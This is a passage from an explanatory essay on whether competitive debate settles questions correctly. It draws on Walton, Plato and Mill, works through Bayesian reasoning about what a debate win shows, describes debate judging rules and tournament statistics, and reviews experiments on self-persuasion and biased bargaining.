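# Competitive debate as a guide to truth, and what taking sides does to public disputes about science

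## What does it mean to settle a question by debate?

Competitive debate is an organised contest in which two sides, the proposition and the opposition, argue for and against a claim called the motion, and a judge, a panel or an audience decides which side argued better. At most tournaments, speakers do not choose their side. In the British Parliamentary format, the main international format for universities, each round has four teams of two, with two teams on each side. In Athwart's *Against Competitive Debate*, John Ehrett, a lawyer who debated through school and college, quotes a championship motion in which speakers had to argue, from China's position, over whether to grant Hong Kong universal suffrage.

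Like debate tournaments, courtroom trials, televised election debates and public challenges with prize money set sides against each other and leave the decision to someone else. Any such procedure is called an adversarial format, whether participants choose their sides or are assigned them.

Settling a question can mean ending the argument or finding the answer. A court settles a case by giving a verdict, after which the parties stop arguing and act on it, even if the verdict was wrong. An engineer settles why a bridge fell by finding the cause. A debate nearly always produces a verdict, but that doesn't mean anyone has found the answer.

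### Contest and joint inquiry

The logician Douglas Walton, in *Informal Logic*, sorts arguments by what the people in them are trying to do. In a formal debate, he writes, each side seeks a verbal victory by impressing the judge or the audience. The rules set who speaks and for how long, and some forbid the nastier personal attacks, which makes debate somewhat better than a quarrel. But the rules are often permissive, and a fallacy that wins over the audience counts as good tactics. Walton concludes that the standards of good debating are not a reliable guide to the standards of reasonable argument.

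People conducting an inquiry start with a question none of them can answer, whereas debaters start with two conclusions. Walton's example of an inquiry is the official investigation after an air crash. The investigators try to be neutral, work together, and reason only from premises they all accept as established.

Plenty of good argument fits neither description. Two friends who disagree about socialism each have a position to defend, so neither is neutral. Walton calls this persuasion dialogue and treats it as the model of rational argument. Each person has to prove a thesis from premises the other accepts. Unlike competitive debaters, each also owes the other honest and helpful answers, even when those answers give the other person a premise to use.

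So people can take sides and argue hard within a joint inquiry. It differs from a contest in how a change of position affects the group. A scientist who concedes halfway through a meeting that an objection defeats her explanation has helped the whole group make progress, while a debater who concedes the same thing has probably lost the round and let down a partner. Because debaters keep their sides to the end, listeners also never see which arguments the speakers themselves found convincing, which would be useful to know.

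Walton warns that people make mistakes when one kind of dialogue turns into another and nobody notices. Some shifts do good, as when a divorcing couple stop bargaining over custody and start asking which of them would look after the children better. A public debate on a factual question can lead to a harmful shift, in which people who came to learn the answer hear who won and treat the result of the contest as the finding of an inquiry.

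### Eristic and dialectic

Plato made much the same distinction about 2,400 years ago, between eristic (from a Greek word for strife), which is arguing to win, and dialectic, which is arguing to find out what is true. *Dialectic And Eristic* (2014) describes a search of Greek texts in which both words seem to originate in Plato's own writings.

Plato's best picture of eristic is a comic scene in the *Euthydemus* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1924). Two brothers who teach argument question a boy named Cleinias in front of a crowd. One of them, Euthydemus, asks whether the wise or the foolish learn. Before the boy can reply, the other brother, Dionysodorus, leans over and tells Socrates that Cleinias will lose whichever way he answers. Cleinias says the wise. Euthydemus argues that pupils do not yet know what they are learning, so they are not wise, and therefore the foolish learn. The brothers' followers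 cheer. Dionysodorus then asks which boys learn a passage when the schoolmaster dictates it. Cleinias admits that the wise ones do, which refutes the opposite answer too.

Socrates explains that the brothers are switching between two senses of "learn", which can mean gaining knowledge one lacked or using knowledge one already has to take in something new. A person could master any number of these tricks, he says, and be no wiser about how things really are. He compares them to pulling away a stool just as someone sits down. He then asks the boy what people need in order to live well, and they conclude together that wealth and health do good only to someone who knows how to use them.

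Socrates supplies most of the arguments in that conversation as well, and Cleinias mostly says yes. Plato knew of this complaint, and in his *Theaetetus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1921), Socrates imagines the sophist Protagoras accusing him of scaring a child into a bad answer and then claiming a victory over Protagoras. The imagined Protagoras says that someone who is only scoring points may trip up his opponent as often as he can, but that someone in a real argument has to set the other person on his feet and correct only the slips that are truly that person's own.

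Two other dialogues describe what the better kind of argument requires. In Plato's *Meno* (1924), Socrates says he would simply state his view to a contentious questioner and leave him to refute it, but with a friend he would build on things the friend already admits knowing. In Plato's *Gorgias* (1925), he says he is as glad to be refuted as to refute someone else. He even thinks the loser benefits more, because losing rids him of a false belief. A tournament could not score debates this way.

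Applying Plato's word "eristic" to modern debaters without qualification would be unfair. *Dialectic And Eristic* quotes the historian Theodor Gomperz's observation that people used the word only for others, never for themselves. Debaters are also more candid than the two brothers, since everyone knows that the speakers did not pick their sides. And "eristic" describes an arguer's aim, whereas "contest" describes the rules. Someone can argue honestly in a contest or dishonestly on a committee of inquiry.

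Even stubbornness can be useful in a debate. Schopenhauer, who thought nearly everyone argues to win, noticed that people attack an argument that looks sound because they hope to think of a good reply later, and sometimes they do. *Dialectic And Eristic* gives the example of criminal cases that reopen because a defender kept resisting the evidence of guilt and eventually found new evidence against it, which a more agreeable group might have stopped looking for.

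### Mill's case for hearing opponents

John Stuart Mill makes the strongest classical argument for debate in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). People make mistakes, and Mill argues that their judgement deserves trust only because they can correct it. They cannot do so by experience alone, because somebody has to argue about what the facts mean.

Mill argues that people who hear only one side lose out whether the accepted opinion is false, true or partly true. If it is false, they lose the chance to correct their error. If it is true, they come to hold it as a prejudice, cannot defend it against even a weak objection, and in time forget what it meant. Most often, he thinks, each side has part of the truth, and the dissenter supplies a part that the majority lacks. For Mill, the best warrant fallible people can have for a belief is that anyone may attack it and nobody has yet succeeded.

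Mill writes that "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He applies this even to natural science, so someone who believes that the earth goes round the sun still needs to know why the rival theory fails. He makes an exception for mathematics, where he thinks all the argument is on one side.

Mill wants people to hear opposing arguments from those "who actually believe them" and who do their utmost for them. He considers a teacher's summary of the opposing view, with the refutation attached, inadequate. If no such opponents exist, he would have people invent some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could think up. A student arguing an assigned side is therefore his second choice, after a sincere opponent.

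A defender of competitive debate can reasonably reply that a speaker with a trophy at stake also does his or her utmost. Mill regretted the loss of the medieval school disputations, which forced pupils to understand the opinion opposed to their own, and a debating tournament is about as close to those as modern education comes. This seems right as a point about education, but an assigned speaker cannot draw on a believer's experience of what convinced her, which objections still bother her, and what would change her mind.

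Mill also concedes that free discussion does not cure sectarianism and often makes it worse. He thinks the clash of opinions benefits "the calmer and more disinterested bystander", while the committed partisan may get nothing from it. Later writers have doubted whether there are enough such bystanders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* notes that people seldom meet dissent with an open mind, and a clever fallacy can leave a listener with worse beliefs than before. Whether arguing improves anyone's beliefs appears to depend heavily on the setting.

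Mill also wants questions to stay open to challenge, so that someone can make a better case next year or next century. His argument doesn't require a winner, whereas a debate ends at a fixed time with a declared winner. Someone could accept Mill's whole chapter and still wonder whether the winner of a debate was right.

### What a win is worth as evidence

If someone who missed the debate hears only that the proposition won, how much should that change their mind about the motion?

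We can measure this with the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To use invented figures, if the proposition wins 60% of debates when the motion is true and 40% when it is false, a win for the proposition has a Bayes factor of 60/40, or 1.5.

Suppose there are 200 debates, 100 on true motions and 100 on false ones. The proposition wins 60 of the debates on true motions and 40 of those on false motions, so the motion is true in 60 of the proposition's 100 wins. Someone who thought a motion was 50% likely to be true should therefore raise that to 60% after the proposition wins.

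For other starting points it is easier to work in odds, because the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the news = odds before the news × Bayes factor

If the proposition wins, the odds that it is true should be multiplied by 60/40, or 1.5. Someone who began at 50% (odds of 1 to 1) moves to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. Someone who began at 20% (1 to 4) moves to 1.5 to 4, about 27%, and someone who began at 90% moves only to about 93%. If the proposition loses, the factor is 40/60, and the person who began at 50% should drop to 40%. These changes are small, given how final a verdict feels to the people in the room.

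Now suppose the proposition wins 70% of the time when the motion is true and 70% of the time when it is false. The Bayes factor is then 1, so a win is no evidence about the motion. Cleinias is the extreme case, because the brothers would have refuted him whichever answer he gave. Their refutation therefore gave the crowd no evidence about who learns.

Repeating the debate can help. Five wins in a row, each with a factor of 1.5, give a combined factor of about 7.6, which would raise a 50% belief to 88%. But this calculation assumes that the results are independent of each other, given whether the motion is true. If the same gifted speaker won all five debates with the same speech, the later wins would add very little evidence to the first.

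All of this concerns only the verdict. Someone who sat through the debate also heard the arguments and can weigh them, though cautiously, because they are filtered evidence, meaning evidence chosen by someone who wants others to believe a particular conclusion. A listener may learn a great deal from a debate even if its verdict has a Bayes factor of 1. Mill hoped for this kind of benefit, which does not depend on the size of the Bayes factor.

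### Three claims that often run together

Critics of debate tend to make several complaints at once. Ehrett's essay in Athwart is a good example, partly because he was very good at debating and enjoyed it. He argues that when each side brings its own moral standard to a round, judges can only go on qualities like poise and verbal fluency. He also argues that voicing other people's convictions, round after round, weakens a speaker's moral clarity. He may be right about both, but the first complaint is about judges and the second is about debaters, so evidence for one doesn't support the other.

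Debate could fail to settle a question correctly for at least three reasons: judges may reward something other than correctness, arguing may bias the arguer, and team loyalty may bias the audience. Any one of these could be true without the others, and each calls for a different remedy. A better scoring system might improve the judging, but it would not help listeners who had picked a team before the debate began.

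If judges reward something other than correctness, the Bayes factor of a win falls towards 1. In the American Parliamentary style, the proposing team chooses its own motion and prepares it in advance. According to *Speculations on improving debating*, many teams choose a nearly undeniable one, yet their opponents win most of the rounds. If this is right, skilled rebuttal can beat a near-truism. But this is one debater's impression, with no count of rounds behind it, and judges may just dislike teams that pick safe motions.

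The claim about the arguer would matter even if every judge were perfect. In *Speculations on improving debating*, the same writer remembers silencing a nagging doubt, more than once, with a quick, plausible reply that turned out to be wrong. This worry applies to defending any position, and its clearest form is self-persuasion, in which speakers' own beliefs shift towards the side they have to argue. In a passage of the *Republic* quoted in *Dialectic And Eristic*, Plato fears instead that young people who refute others for fun, like puppies tearing at whoever comes near, soon stop believing anything they believed before. These are different harms, and a remedy for one could make the other worse. The evidence for either so far consists of personal recollections and expressions of concern.

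Even if two honest experts debated carefully before a scrupulous judge, half the audience might still reject the answer because of who gave it. This kind of team loyalty is usually called identity-protective reasoning, which means judging evidence so as to stay in line with one's group. Some research suggests that arguments do little to move people on matters close to their identity, such as politics and religion, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites a critique of that research by the political scientist Alexander Coppock. Mill had already written that partisans reject a truth all the more violently when it comes from people they regard as opponents.

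## What does a debating judge reward?

Judging is the easiest part of a debate to examine, because debating organisations publish the rules their judges follow. The rules for the British Parliamentary format are in the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC) *Debating and Judging Manual*, which senior judges compiled for the 2015 championship in Malaysia. WUDC still treats the manual as the authority on the format, and the organisers of the 2026 championship in Sofia made the latest update. The test for winning seems to have changed little. A Peruvian student tournament used a Spanish adaptation of a later edition in December 2025, and its rulebook, DebateUP's *Liga universitaria* (2025), has the same test in nearly the same words.

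### A round from start to finish

A round begins when the organisers announce the motion and show which teams will meet in which room, and on which side. Deane explains in *The Debating Handbook* that organisers allocate the positions at random. The speeches start 15 minutes after the announcement. Until then, the two members of each team may talk only to each other, not to a coach, and may use electronic devices only as stopwatches or offline dictionaries. Because they can't look up facts, the eight students in a debate have to rely on what they remember.

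Each student gives one seven-minute speech, and the two sides alternate. The first proposition speaker defines the motion. The two opening teams give the first four speeches, and the two closing teams give the last four. A closing team has to add something new without contradicting the opening team on its own side. Debaters call such a contradiction knifing. The last speaker on each side sums up, and the final opposition speaker may not introduce new arguments because nobody could answer them.

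Between the first and sixth minutes of a speech, opponents can stand to offer a point of information, which is a question or comment of up to 15 seconds. The speaker chooses whose to take but should accept at least one. The questioner then sits down and cannot follow up. These points are the only direct questioning in nearly an hour of speeches, and a speaker who answers evasively can carry on with the speech.

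The judges then have about 15 minutes to rank the teams from first to fourth. They try to reach a consensus, but vote if they can't, and they may not declare a tie. Tournaments give three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for fourth.

The judges rank teams, so a round may not produce a winning side. If the two proposition teams finish first and fourth, each side has three points. Someone who hears that the best team argued for the motion learns very little about how the case for the motion fared overall, because the worst team argued for it too.

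### Persuasive about what?

Under the manual, teams win by being persuasive about what their side has to prove, which debaters call its burdens. Some burdens come from the wording of the motion. If the motion is that the state should give law-abiding citizens priority for vaccines in a major epidemic, the proposition only has to defend that priority during major epidemics.

Other burdens come from the arguments teams choose to make. In the manual's example, the motion is that assassination is a legitimate tool of foreign policy, and the opposition argues that assassination breaks international law. The proposition agrees, but gives reasons why an illegal act can still be legitimate. Both sides now accept the illegality, so the opposition gains nothing by proving it in more detail. The opposition has to show that illegality makes the act illegitimate, and a judge should notice if it never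 does.

Judges may not apply their own moral standards either. If one side argues that war is always wrong and the other defends a particular invasion by its benefits, the judges have to decide which standard the teams defended better. A judge who simply assumes that only consequences matter has made a mistake. Judges who follow these rules should not have to fall back on poise and fluency, as Ehrett complained they do. The manual treats style as a way of getting reasons across, so a well-delivered sentence that gives no reason should earn no credit.

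Judges don't always meet the official standard. The manual warns against the common error of deciding quickly on a hunch and then constructing a justification to fit, and says panels are especially prone to this when all the judges agree from the start. But the standard is more demanding than critics of debate sometimes suppose. Judges are supposed to follow the logic of an argument, notice contradictions and ignore empty rhetoric. The rules are much weaker on whether the facts in the argument are true.

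### The ordinary intelligent voter

Judges imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter" to keep their own opinions out of the result. This voter reads newspapers often and in depth, but not technical journals. The voter has no settled view on the motion, can follow a complicated argument once someone explains it, and does not fall for fallacies. The voter comes from no particular country, so a speaker must explain a local example even when everyone in the room is local. The World Universities Debating Championships manual concedes that few real people, perhaps none, fit this description.

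Because the voter lacks specialist knowledge, a speaker who mentions the Laffer curve, an economic idea about tax rates and tax revenue, should get no credit unless he or she explains it, even if all the judges studied economics. In an example from DebateUP, the voter knows from years of headlines that North Korea tests nuclear weapons, but does not know how the tests turned out. A team can therefore take the tests for granted but needs to argue for any claim about their results.

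Judges must also keep to what the speakers said, unless a claim plainly contradicts common knowledge or is otherwise wildly implausible. They may not complete a team's unfinished argument, or mark a team down because of a rebuttal its opponents missed.

These are sensible rules for a competition. Without them, the result would depend on which judges a team got, and a team assigned an unpopular side would start at a disadvantage. If a judge privately rebutted an argument, the speaker would lose to an objection he or she had no chance to answer, and the judge could be wrong. Tournament judges also have very different expertise, and it would be unfair if a claim about fisheries was accepted in one room but lost a team the debate in the next because that panel included a marine biologist.

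### What happens to a false claim

The same rules protect a false claim that sounds plausible. WSDC's *Judge Training* (2023), prepared for judges at the World Schools Debating Championships, gives an example in which the proposition claims that the UK produced a million electric cars last year and the opposition does not challenge the figure. One of the judges works in the field and knows that the correct number is 39,000, but must not reject the argument for that reason.

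Under the world universities debating rules, judges should give at least some credit to any supported argument that isn't wildly implausible or contradictory, unless another team rebuts it. An argument that opponents ignore is, in the manual's words, "still as true in the context of the debate" as when the speaker made it. Even a seriously implausible argument keeps a little weight if nobody answers it.

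A false claim can still lose the round. Judges look at how well a speaker supports a claim and how much it matters to the case, so a bare statistic may count for little. A well-reasoned argument on the other side can outweigh an unanswered point that depends on several leaps in logic. Opponents may also know the right figure, or see that the argument would fail whatever the figure was. When a team had no chance to reply, as with a new explanation in the last speech, judges have to use more of their own judgement and ask how well the argument would have stood up to an attack.

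Debate is fairly well suited to catching mistakes that a bright newspaper reader could spot by listening closely, such as a contradiction or a missing step, but poorly suited to catching a wrong number or a misdescribed experiment, particularly when the opponents have had 15 minutes to prepare and no internet. The rules can also hurt a correct argument. If the best evidence for a position takes 20 minutes to explain to someone outside the field, a speaker with seven minutes may do better to use a weaker argument that everybody understands.

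Organisers can reduce the problem by supplying some of the facts. DebateUP allows them to show, before the motion, a short paragraph of background that all teams must treat as true. This helps when the organisers know in advance which facts matter and nobody seriously disputes them, but it would not help much if the disagreement were about the facts.

### The same motion in many rooms

Many rooms at a tournament argue the same motion at the same time, so the results can show how much a verdict depends on the motion and how much on everything else. Australs' *Motion Statistics* (2015) lists the results from that year's Australasian university championship, which uses a format with two teams in each room. Over the eight preliminary rounds, the opposition won 172 of 312 debates, or 55%. The results for the five motions argued in more than 20 rooms were as follows.

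| Motion | Proposition wins | Opposition wins | Chance that two rooms agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| We would choose a digital existence over a physical one | 14 | 15 | 48% |
| Members of the International Criminal Court should have to violate sovereignty to make arrests for it | 11 | 17 | 51% |
| People in states with rampant corruption should evade tax | 8 | 14 | 52% |
| Western states should block families' ransom payments for captives of ISIS | 14 | 8 | 52% |
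| University trustees should be personally liable for sexual crimes by students against other students | 8 | 18 | 56% |

The last column is the chance that two different rooms, drawn at random, gave the win to the same side. For the motion on digital existence, the 29 rooms form 406 pairs. The proposition won both rooms in 91 pairs and the opposition won both in 105, so the same side won both in 196 pairs, or 48%. For the motion on trustees, the figure is 181 pairs out of 325, or 56%. If every room had tossed a coin, the expected figure would be 50%. If one side had won 25 of the 26 rooms on trustees, the figure would have been 92%.

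Someone who heard the result from one room would therefore have had almost no idea which side won next door. If there is a right answer about digital existence, judges in at least 14 of the 29 rooms gave the win to the wrong side. They were deciding which team argued better, so this is no criticism of them. Each room had different speakers, arguments and judges, and we can't tell from the win counts which of these mattered most.

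The opposition won 18 of the 26 debates on trustees, but combining the rooms this way doesn't show why. It may be wrong to blame trustees, or the case against blaming them may be easier to make in a few minutes. Australs labels the motion "imbalanced", as an organiser naturally would, because a lopsided tally suggests that the motion was unfair to one side. The result may also be luck, since a fair coin tossed 26 times would split at least that unevenly about one time in 13.

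Organisers try hard to avoid lopsided motions. In the World Universities Debating Championships manual, the first question on the checklist for choosing a motion is whether both sides could equally well win, and the manual advises organisers to consider whether this holds for beginners as well as experts. If organisers always succeeded, the proposition would win half the time whether a motion was true or false, so the Bayes factor of a win would be exactly 1.

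At the Australasian tournament, teams also helped choose the motions. Organisers offered three in each round, and each team could veto one. In the round that included digital existence, 34 of the 39 proposition teams vetoed a motion to let people erase others' memories of them, and 29 of the 39 opposition teams vetoed a motion that love with an artificial intelligence is as valid as love with a human. Most debates were about digital existence because it was the motion left. The debates are therefore not a random sample of how teams would have argued any given motion.

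The win counts come from questions of policy and value that organisers chose because good speakers could argue either side, and teams then removed the ones they thought they would lose. If the motion were that the earth is flat, the same side would presumably win in nearly every room. Tournaments don't set such motions, so we can learn little from their results about debates where the question is factual and most of the evidence is on one side.

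### Policy debate and the scoring rule

Competitors study what judges reward and give them more of it, and over several decades this can change a format a great deal. The usual example is policy debate, an American format for schools and colleges. Two teams of two argue over a plan to carry out a broad policy, such as reforming the criminal justice system. The topic stays the same for a year, so teams arrive with large files of research.

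McCordick (2017), who debated for four years in high school, writes that if a team failed to answer an argument, judges counted it as true, however silly it was. Teams realised that they could win by making more arguments than their opponents had time to answer, so they began to read them out at more than 300 words a minute, a practice called spreading. Claiming enormous consequences also helped teams win, because an unanswered claim that a policy would cause nuclear war outweighs almost anything. McCordick gives the example of an argument that a new retirement programme would trigger a nuclear war.

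This depends on judges who put aside what they know. A judge who used common sense would give the retirement argument almost no weight, answered or not. But when judges see their job as tracking which arguments got a reply, speakers have little reason to make fewer arguments or better ones. British Parliamentary judges also credit unanswered arguments, but they weigh them by how well the speaker supported them. They can't credit a speech that a newspaper reader couldn't follow, so speakers have a good reason to slow down.

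Some policy debaters stopped debating the topic and argued about debate itself, for instance that their opponents should lose for breaking some norm of fair debating. John Bredehoft, who debated from 1972 to 1980, wrote in reply to McCordick that he had spoken out against this in the late 1970s, although he admitted doing some of it himself. He minded the speed much less, and thought it a fun tactic that debaters soon found useless in the outside world.

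Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks that every kind of competitive debate suffers from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Judges' decisions are supposed to measure good argument, but debaters aim at the decisions, and over time they find ways of winning that have little to do with arguing well. Habryka repeats a story about a college debater who won several high-level rounds by telling pirate stories for most of his time, then arguing that debate was so broken that everyone would do better to spend the time learning history.

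Habryka sees the speed mainly as a symptom. He can imagine a court working perfectly well with everyone talking at double speed. But nothing in the system stopped the speeches from getting faster, so he worries that nothing would stop worse habits either. Nobody spoke fast in his own school debates, but he remembers speakers relying on terrible studies that opponents had no practical way to challenge, and keeping an argument obscure until the final minute, when it was too late to reply.

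One person who disagreed with Habryka had competed in Stoa, a league for Christian homeschoolers in the United States, and then spent four years in British Parliamentary debate at college. This debater had also judged policy debate at public schools and was not surprised by Habryka's account of it, but had never seen anything close to it in British Parliamentary rounds. Many Stoa judges are parents and other local people with no debating background, who do not tolerate nonsense or very fast speech. The debater also credits the league's culture, including involved parents and students who want to be different from the public-school circuit. Stoa competitors challenged bad studies too, and the debater often had to defend the methods behind the evidence. Lay judges can be biased, but the debater thinks the benefits of using them outweigh this.

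Christopher McNally, who judged school debates for eight years, took a similar view in a comment on McCordick's article. He blamed the judges for the decline, because no rule required them to give a ridiculous argument the same weight as a good one. He himself judged on logic and evidence.

These are all personal accounts, and nobody in the exchange had counted anything, but they agree that debaters adapt to whoever is judging them. The history of American school debate supports this but also suggests that good habits are hard to keep. In 1979 an executive from Phillips Petroleum, which sponsored the national league, watched the championship and couldn't understand it. The league responded by creating Lincoln-Douglas debate, a format about values that was meant to reward persuasive speaking. According to McCordick, it soon became fast and obscure as well. In 2002 Ted Turner, the founder of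 CNN, pushed the league to add a third format, Public Forum, that any reasonably informed person could judge. McCordick found it by far the easiest to follow, but by 2017 it was speeding up too. Saying that a format is for the general public doesn't seem to be enough, and a league probably has to keep putting members of the public on its judging panels.

Even then, lay judges can only guard against faults they notice. A parent will object to a speech delivered at 300 words a minute, or to pirates, but is no more likely than an experienced judge to know how many electric cars the UK makes.

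Many debaters would say this criticism misunderstands the purpose of debate. Rick Brundage, also replying to McCordick, argued that debate was never a method of finding the truth. It teaches students to make the best case they can to a particular audience, and to put themselves in that audience's place. This is a fair defence of debate as education, though anyone who makes it gives up any claim that the winner is more likely to be right.

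The debater from Stoa made a slightly stronger claim. One case in the league called for cutting the funding for air marshals, the armed guards on passenger planes, and the debater doubted that many students would have come to agree with it without a season of opponents attacking it. A year-long topic gives debaters time to look things up between rounds, which British Parliamentary teams lack. Some opponent will probably have checked a false figure by the tenth weekend, though it may win on the first.

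## Does arguing for a side change what the arguer believes?

People who argue for a position usually believed it before they started, so comparing their beliefs with everyone else's shows little about how arguing affects beliefs. A debating tournament avoids this problem because organisers assign the sides at random. If the two sides have the same beliefs before the draw and different beliefs after it, the assignment must have caused the difference.

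In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) looked for self-persuasion among debaters at four tournaments in the British Parliamentary format. The first two were in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019. The pandemic moved the other two online, Amsterdam in 2020 and the London School of Economics in 2021. In all, 473 debaters from 58 countries argued 19 motions. Most were students. The debaters had more than two years of experience on average, and a few had done well at European and world championships.

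Each debater filled in a survey at the start of the tournament, before hearing any motions. In each round they filled in two more, one after the 15 minutes of preparation, just before the first speech, and one after the last speech, before the judges announced the ranking. The survey before the speeches matters most, because by then debaters knew their side and had prepared a case for it, but had not yet heard their opponents.

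### What the researchers measured

One motion was that the house regrets the EU's introduction of freedom of movement. To measure factual beliefs, Schwardmann and colleagues asked how likely it was that more than 35% of UK citizens in a 2018 Eurobarometer poll thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. If true, this would help the side arguing for the motion.

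To measure confidence, the researchers asked debaters how likely it was that a proposition team would come first in at least half of the other rooms debating the same motion. The question left out the debater's own room, so thinking herself a brilliant speaker gave her no reason to answer high. To measure attitudes, the researchers had debaters divide up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one that campaigns for free movement, a cause that fits the opposition's side of the motion.

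None of these questions is about whether the debater agrees with the motion. The factual ones are the most useful here because they have correct answers.

The researchers also paid for accuracy. A debater who gave a statement a probability of p had this chance of winning a cash prize:

- 1 − (1 − p)² if the statement was true
- 1 − p² if it was false

Suppose a debater is 70% sure that the statement about the poll is true. If she answers 70%, her chance of the prize is 91% if the statement is true and 51% if it is false, which averages 79% by her own estimate. If she exaggerates and answers 90%, her chances are 99% and 19%, and the average falls to 75%. People do best under this rule by reporting what they think, so a debater who exaggerated only to appear loyal to her side would have expected to lose money.

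### What happened to their beliefs

At the start of the tournament, the two sides gave the same answers to the factual questions on average, but after 15 minutes of preparation their average answers differed. The table shows the difference between proposition and opposition debaters. A positive number means that each side leaned towards its own case.

| Measure | Just before the debate | Just after the debate |
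|---|---|---|
| Probability of facts that help the proposition | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Probability that the proposition does well in other rooms (online tournaments only) | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donation that favours the proposition's cause, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 of a step | 0.20 of a step |

Across all four tournaments, the gap in confidence before the debate was 5.9 points, but only the online debaters were asked about their confidence again afterwards. The gap in donations before the debate was small enough to be due to chance. After the debate, the gap was harder to explain by chance but was still only a fifth of a step.

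After the two sides had spent an hour listening to the same speeches, the gap between them on facts had narrowed a little and the gap in confidence had widened a little, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a halving of the factual gap, but it could easily have missed a smaller change.

The disagreement that the draw had created an hour earlier mostly survived, even though the debaters took in each other's arguments. In the online tournaments, the average number of arguments they could list for the opposing side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The debates also seem to have reduced the difference in factual beliefs between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters from about 5 points to about 1, perhaps because many of them were arguing against their own politics.

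The gap also lasted into the second day of the online tournaments, when a final survey repeated the factual questions from the first one. The gap was still about 80% as large as it had been right after the debates, even though the debaters had argued about other topics in between. Nobody followed them beyond that day.

Participants in some laboratory studies may take their assigned side as a hint about which side is right, because they assume the experimenter had a reason for assigning it, but tournament debaters know that the draw is random. The debaters might also have guessed the hypothesis and tried to confirm it, but only 19% guessed anything close to it, and removing them did not shrink the effect.

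### Money, experience and knowing about the bias

At the online tournaments, the researchers randomly varied the prize for accuracy between 5 and 50 euros. The larger prize made no visible difference to beliefs about facts. The gap in confidence fell from about 9 points to about 5. That drop would matter if it were real, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

Larger stakes could still matter. The judges, who answered the same factual questions without having a side to argue, had about a 69% chance of winning the prize, against 65% or 66% for the debaters. When the prize was 50 euros, having a side therefore cost a debater about 2 euros per question. Someone might well make more effort to avoid a mistake that would lose them their job.

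Experience seemed to reduce the factual gap, which was about 10 points among debaters with less than the median number of years in debating and about 4 among those with more. But the gap in confidence was about 6 points in both groups. We also can't be sure that debating for longer caused the smaller factual gap. People who are easily carried away by their own speeches may give up debating sooner, or experienced debaters may know more facts.

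Schwardmann and colleagues paid the judges, most of whom had debating experience, to forecast each side's answers, and the judges predicted the effect. They expected a factual gap of about 10 points online, where the actual gap was 8, and their forecasts of confidence were almost exactly right. People in the debating community evidently know about self-persuasion but are still subject to it.

Part of the explanation is that debaters spent their preparation time looking for arguments and found, on average, almost one more for their own side than for the other. They were then judging the issue from evidence they had filtered themselves. They could have corrected for this by remembering that they had searched mainly on one side, but apparently they didn't correct enough. The researchers estimate that the imbalance in arguments explains 44% of the gap in confidence but only 14% of the gap in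 factual beliefs, so something else must explain most of the factual gap.

Believing a case may also help a debater argue it. Judges gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their side, even when the debaters had reported those beliefs before they knew the motion. The evidence is weak, since a link this strong would appear by chance somewhat less than one time in ten. If the link is real, debaters who want to win have a reason not to resist self-persuasion very hard.

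### How big is the effect?

The gaps on facts and confidence are each about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. If we picked one debater at random from each side, the proposition debater would give the more favourable answer on the facts about 57 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. Both sides seem to have moved by similar amounts, so a typical debater moved only three or four points because of the assignment, and most did not come to believe in their assigned cause.

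The results also varied a lot between motions. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the factual gap was more than three times its usual size, while on a couple of others the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. A study of only one motion could therefore have reached a very different conclusion.

Earlier laboratory experiments found much larger effects. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that their effect, averaged over all three measures, was 21% of the average in seven earlier studies. The figure would be about 28% for the two kinds of belief alone, without the donations, where the effect was very small. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that journals preferred to publish striking results, and that laboratory researchers picked topics on which people were likely to persuade themselves. Both explanations seem likely, and they are good reasons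 to trust the smaller estimate for debaters.

The smaller number may still be too low for people who argue for a living. These debaters had a side for 15 minutes of preparation and an hour of speeches, and then a new draw gave them another. A lawyer may work for one client for years, and a campaigner may never argue the other side. Their beliefs might keep drifting or settle after the first week, and we can't tell which from a two-day tournament.

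### The mock trials

In the best-known laboratory experiment, one participant plays a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision, and another plays the driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and background, then have 30 minutes to agree on a payment. If they fail, the plaintiff gets the amount a real judge awarded after reading the same pages. Each side pays $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal.

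Before bargaining, both participants privately guess the judge's award, with a reward for getting close. Both have the same information, yet across a series of these experiments, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice the defendants'. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were also much more likely to end up in front of the judge. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had already studied bargaining games where failure to agree led to a strike, and found that strikes lasted longer when the two parties were more biased about what was fair.

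In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995) changed the mock trial so that some participants learned their role before reading the file and others only afterwards. Those who knew their role while reading disagreed more about the judge's award and about what would be fair, by roughly one standard deviation on each, and they failed to settle more often. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) argue in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* that the bias seems to arise largely during reading, because people weigh each piece of information according to which side it helps. Tournament debaters learn the motion and their side together, so they never get to consider the question before they have a side.

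Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found largely similar results. The bias was still substantial but about half as big, at 0.65 standard deviations for fairness and 0.39 for the judge's award. Effects fairly often shrink when famous experiments are repeated, and this result supports the suspicion that the early laboratory figures were too high.

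The mock trials also produced a remedy. Telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponent but not in themselves. So in *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had half of a new group write down the weaknesses in their own case after reading the file.

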